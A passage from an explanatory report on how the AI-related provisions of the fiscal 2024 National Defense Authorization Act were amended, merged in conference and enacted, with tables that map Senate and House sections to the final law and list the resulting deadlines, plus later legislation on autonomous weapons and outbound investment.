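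The other AI provision became section 230. It required the Secretary of Defense to review the department's investment in AI within 180 days and sort it into categories, including machine learning, deep learning, robotics and natural language processing. The Secretary would then have 120 days to send Congress a report comparing the findings with the department's AI strategies. The categories overlap because deep learning is a form of machine learning, so the department would have needed its own rules to avoid counting the same project twice.

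The printed text does not name each provision's sponsor, but the clerk read the sponsors' names aloud, and the Congressional Record lists them in the same order as the provisions. On that basis, Manchin sponsored the council and Warner the investment review. The evidence for Warner is stronger, because the Congressional Record (2022) shows that he had submitted an amendment with the same heading and opening words for the previous year's bill.

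One amendment in the package, from Iowa Republican Joni Ernst, inserted a new title XI on helping Pacific island countries set up national security councils. This raised the number of every later title in the defense part of the bill by one, so the committee's sections 1605 and 1622 became 1705 and 1722.

### Two texts called H.R. 2670

The Senate put its own text into H.R. 2670 on July 27 and then postponed S. 2226 indefinitely, so S. 2226 went no further as a separate bill.

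From then on, "H.R. 2670" could mean either the House's text of July 14 or the Senate's text of July 27. The Senate's text contains none of the House's provisions except where both chambers had written similar ones. For example, section 1087 is Ken Buck's requirement on AI guidance in the House text, but covers health funding for September 11 responders and survivors in the Senate text.

A source that cites only the bill number can credit a provision to the wrong chamber. For example, the bug bounty appears as section 6097 of H.R. 2670, and the "H.R." suggests that the House wrote it, but it came from the four senators. The date of the version shows which chamber's text it is. Official copies also carry a code, either EH (engrossed in House) for the House's text or EAS (engrossed amendment Senate) for the Senate's.

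## What the conference kept, changed and dropped, and how the bill became law

The conferees built the final act's AI subtitle from six proposals, four from the Senate and two from the House. They kept each proposal's subject but changed some of the terms. They extended the CDAO's buying authority without the higher limit that the House had approved, and made the House's process for responsible AI part of a Senate list of plans.

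### From two bills to one law

The House asked for a conference on September 19, 2023, and the Senate agreed on November 15, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final*. A booklet from the Office of Rep. Hal Rogers lists the votes as 393 to 27 in the House and 90 to 8 in the Senate. The conferees met on November 29 and filed their report, H. Rept. 118-301, on December 6. Committee leaders and their staff had presumably settled most of the text beforehand, since one week is very little time to merge two bills of this size.

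The sharpest procedural dispute in the Senate was over section 7902 of the conference report, which temporarily extended an expiring law on foreign intelligence surveillance. Under Senate Rule 28, a senator can object if conferees add material that neither chamber has passed. LegiScan's *US HB2670* records that senators voted 65 to 35 on December 13 to waive the objection to section 7902, then approved the report 87 to 13.

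On December 14, Mike Rogers asked the House to suspend its rules and pass the bill, as the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2670, National Defense Authorization Act* (2023) shows. This procedure bars amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill 310 to 118, with more Democrats than Republicans in favor. The House's provision against the Pentagon's abortion travel policy had helped turn Democrats against the July bill, but the conferees had dropped it. President Biden signed the act on December 22.

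### Where the AI provisions ended up

The table matches sections of the final act to the earlier proposals by subject and wording.

| Final section | House source | Senate source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 266 | None | Briefing on changes to Directive 3000.09, still due within 30 days |
| 1521 | None | 1725 | CDAO Governing Council kept |
| 1523 | None | 1705 | Data duties kept, now with the CDAO named in the heading |
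| 1524 | None | 1722 | Course and pilot program on digital content provenance |
| 1541 | 826 | None | Buying authority extended to 2029, with no increase in the limit |
| 1542 | None | 6097 | Bug bounty program required on paper, optional in practice |
| 1543 | None | 218 | Competition kept, watermarking redefined |
| 1544(a) | None | 222 | 14 tasks, up from 13 |
| 1544(b) | 220 | None | Responsible AI process tied to a testing framework |
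| 1545 | None | 6098 | Study kept, without a list of partner agencies |
| 6303 | None | 6303 | Chief AI officer for the State Department kept |

Three more proposals probably survived, judging by their subjects. Section 346 appears to contain the House's aerial refueling pilot program, section 350 the Senate's shipyard strategy, and section 7513 the Senate's AI policies for the intelligence agencies.

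Published summaries differ on where two of the sections came from. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* attributes the bug bounty to both bills, and Mondaq's copy of the same alert attributes section 1523 to both. But CSET, which compared the bills before the conference, found both proposals only in the Senate's version, and DefenseScoop reported the bug bounty as a Senate amendment. CSET is more likely to be right, because the Senate's text was also numbered H.R. 2670 and is easy to mistake for the House's.

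### Two proposals in section 1544

Section 1544(a) is the Senate's list of plans and guidance. In the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, the Secretary of Defense's tasks include making sure that the department sets up data repositories that Congress had already required in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. The Secretary must also issue a timeline and guidance for agreeing on common AI terms, but the section sets no date for the agreement itself.

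The final task, on human oversight of AI that generates plans of attack, still sets no minimum level of human involvement.

Section 1544(b) contains the House's process for responsible AI. The committee amendment behind it applied to AI "deemed not responsible" but didn't specify the test. Under the enacted version, the test is whether a system complies with a testing and evaluation framework that puts responsible AI principles into practice. Testers therefore have a definite standard to check against, but the CDAO, which promotes AI across the department, also selects that framework.

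If a system fails the assessment, the department must report the failure and fix it. If the fix does not work, the department must stop using the system until it finds one that does. The section has no exception for urgent need. By contrast, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon before it is fielded in a case of "urgent military need".

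However, the section sets no time limit for repairs, so the department could keep using a system that had failed its assessment for as long as it was still trying to fix it.

When writing its criteria, the department must consider weaknesses that China, Russia or other adversaries could exploit with their own AI. It must also explain the process to the people who develop AI systems and the troops who use them.

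Because the final act combined the two proposals, the Senate's 120-day deadline covers everything in section 1544. The department therefore had about four months to finish 14 tasks and implement the House's process across the military, including the combatant commands. That is very little time for a process that could take working systems out of service. The section sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

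### A longer authority with the old limit

Section 1541 keeps the yearly limit on the CDAO's new contracts at $75 million, leaving out the House's increase. It changes the years the limit covers to fiscal 2024 through 2029 and moves the end of the authority to October 1, 2029.

Over those six fiscal years, the CDAO can commit up to $450 million to new contracts under this authority. The House's limit of $125 million a year would have allowed $750 million over the same period.

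The conferees also strengthened the staffing rule. The new wording requires the office to have at least ten full-time employees "at any given time" while the authority lasts, so the Secretary cannot comply by assigning ten people once and then letting the number fall.

Section 1541 gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 30 days to send Congress a plan for delegating and using the authority, and gave the CDAO 90 days to demonstrate a capability delivered under it. The CDAO also had to list the needs and funding connected with its contracting powers, and explain when using another agency's might work better. These requirements suggest that Congress wanted to see more use of the existing authority before enlarging it, though the section gives no reason for leaving out the increase.

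### Bug bounties, watermarks and vulnerabilities

Section 1542 required the CDAO to develop a bug bounty program for foundational AI models within 180 days, but provided only that the CDAO "may carry out" the program. A further clause clarifies that the department can add such a model to its operations without running the program. The CDAO could therefore comply by writing a plan and briefing Congress on it within a year.

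It is less certain that the conferees weakened the Senate's version. CSET's summary suggests they did, because it describes Senate section 6097 as a direction to "develop and implement" a program. But a one-sentence summary could easily miss the difference between "shall" and "may", so the senators' amendment may already have permitted the program rather than required it. The conferees kept the wording of the definition of a foundational model and the requirement about contracts.

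Section 1543 corrected the Senate's odd definition of watermarking. The enacted version defines it as embedding data that attributes content to generative AI, with no need to detect the content first. A developer could therefore enter the competition with a tool that marks images as a model produces them. The section defines detection separately, as the "positive identification" of the use of generative AI in making the content.

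The final text also named the contest the Generative AI Detection and Watermark Competition and assigned it to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

The conferees changed who was responsible for the vulnerability study in section 1545. The Senate had assigned it to the CDAO and a list of partner agencies. The enacted section makes the Secretary responsible and names no partners, although it still requires the CDAO to give an interim briefing.

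The study had to cover both single models and interactions between several military AI applications. Two systems that each pass their tests might behave unexpectedly together, for example if one acts on the other's mistaken output. The Secretary also had to assess whether tools that help commanders make decisions would keep working under attack, and whether people could trace how those tools reached their results. The study also had to identify research gaps that the department had left unfunded or underfunded.

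### AI provisions outside the subtitle

AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) shows that House section 266, the notice requirement for autonomous weapons policy, became section 251. The text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) requires the Secretary to brief the defense committees within 30 days "after making a modification" to Directive 3000.09, so Congress can learn of a change after it has taken effect.

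Section 1521 established the CDAO Governing Council by rewriting part of the fiscal 2019 NDAA. The membership list in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C ("Cyberspace-Related Matters")* starts with the Joint Staff's J-6, the directorate for communications and computer networks.

Section 1523 requires the CDAO to develop a baseline of the data that intelligence agencies, military departments and combatant commands hold on important foreign positions and relationships in cyberspace. CSET had described the Senate version as supplying data and analysis for offensive and defensive information operations, meaning efforts to influence an adversary or resist its influence.

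The conference kept the Senate's proposal on digital content provenance as section 1524. According to CSET's summary, the original proposal provided for training the Defense Department's public affairs and media specialists in the risks of digital forgery and the tools for authenticating content.

### What did not become law

The conferees dropped the Casey-Cornyn amendment on investment in China, the most prominent AI-related proposal aimed at private business. The Senate had adopted it by a large majority, but the House bill had no equivalent.

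The conference also appears to have dropped the report on AI in financial services. According to CSET, the regulators would have told Congress where the industries they oversee used AI most and what further powers the regulators themselves might need. Both proposals reached well beyond the Defense Department, unlike the provisions in the AI subtitle.

Four defense proposals have no section of their own in that subtitle:

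- The House's study of a central platform for autonomy software (264)
- The House's framework for classifying autonomous capabilities (930)
- Ken Buck's requirement that the department follow auditors' advice on AI (1087)
- The Senate's review of AI investment (230)

Their absence does not prove that the conferees rejected them, because other AI proposals ended up elsewhere in the act. Section 1544 partly overlaps with Buck's proposal, since it requires department-wide guidance on AI adoption and on measuring performance. The closest match to the investment review is the list of needs and funding in section 1541, but that list covers only the CDAO's contracting powers, not all of the department's AI spending.

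Even when a proposal clearly failed, the conferees did not always explain why. In an entry that Wifcon reproduces, they describe a Senate proposal to let the department withhold payments from contractors accused of giving gratuities to officials. They note that the House had no similar provision, then write only "The Senate recedes."

### Deadlines and later laws

The act gave the department many deadlines in 2024. The dates below come from counting the periods in sections 1541 to 1545 from the day the act was signed.

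| Due by | Requirement |
|---|---|
| January 21, 2024 | Plan for the CDAO's buying authority |
| March 21, 2024 | Demonstration of a capability bought under that authority |
| April 20, 2024 | All of section 1544, and a briefing on the framework for the watermarking competition |
| May 20, 2024 | Briefing on section 1544 |
| June 19, 2024 | Bug bounty program developed, and interim briefing on the vulnerability study |
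| September 17, 2024 | Start of the competition |
| December 22, 2024 | Final vulnerability report, and briefing on bug bounties |

Outsiders have trouble checking whether the department met these deadlines, because most of the results were briefings or internal plans. The final vulnerability report had to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the section did not require anyone to publish it.

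The competition had little time in any case. If the department had taken the full 270 days to set it up, the first briefing on results would have been due two weeks later, on October 1, 2024. The authority to run it expired on December 31, 2025, which would have left about 15 months for inventors to enter and for the military to move a successful tool into production.

Congress asked about the department's AI strategy again in the fiscal 2025 NDAA. Akin Gump reports that section 1007 required a briefing on how the department was carrying out its Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, dated June 27, 2023. The 2018 strategy therefore already had a successor when Congress ordered its periodic review in section 1544, which also covers "any successor strategy".

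Section 251 covered only changes in policy on autonomous weapons, and Pentagon officials had disclosed little about which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). Congress went further in section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act, which requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later legislative text archived by AGORA would also require notice of each waiver under the directive, with the reason for it and how long it is expected to last.

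The outbound investment proposal took longer to become law. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* describes its return in the Senate's package for fiscal 2025, where it covered China, North Korea, Russia and Iran and required notice to the Treasury. Congress left it out of that year's defense act but enacted outbound investment rules in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. These rules are stricter than the Casey-Cornyn amendment because they allow the Treasury to prohibit some investments as well as require notice of others.

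The Senate's fiscal 2026 bill revived the idea of a report on AI in finance, with a narrower scope. FedScoop's *NDAA calls for Treasury-led report on AI to fight money laundering* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted financial regulators to assess how well AI worked in money-laundering investigations. This proposal probably failed too. America's Credit Unions' *Final NDAA text contains no credit union sought provisions* reports that the final text had no financial services title because the House and Senate disagreed on policy.

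The fiscal 2026 act also addressed the security of the military's own AI and machine learning, in section 1512, which is listed in GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Two years earlier, section 1544 had required a plan on the same subject, among other plans.

In 2026 both Armed Services Committees approved new language on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's version is more detailed, while the House's would leave the Pentagon more discretion while requiring it to update Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon revises the directive, section 251 of the 2023 act will require it to brief Congress within 30 days.
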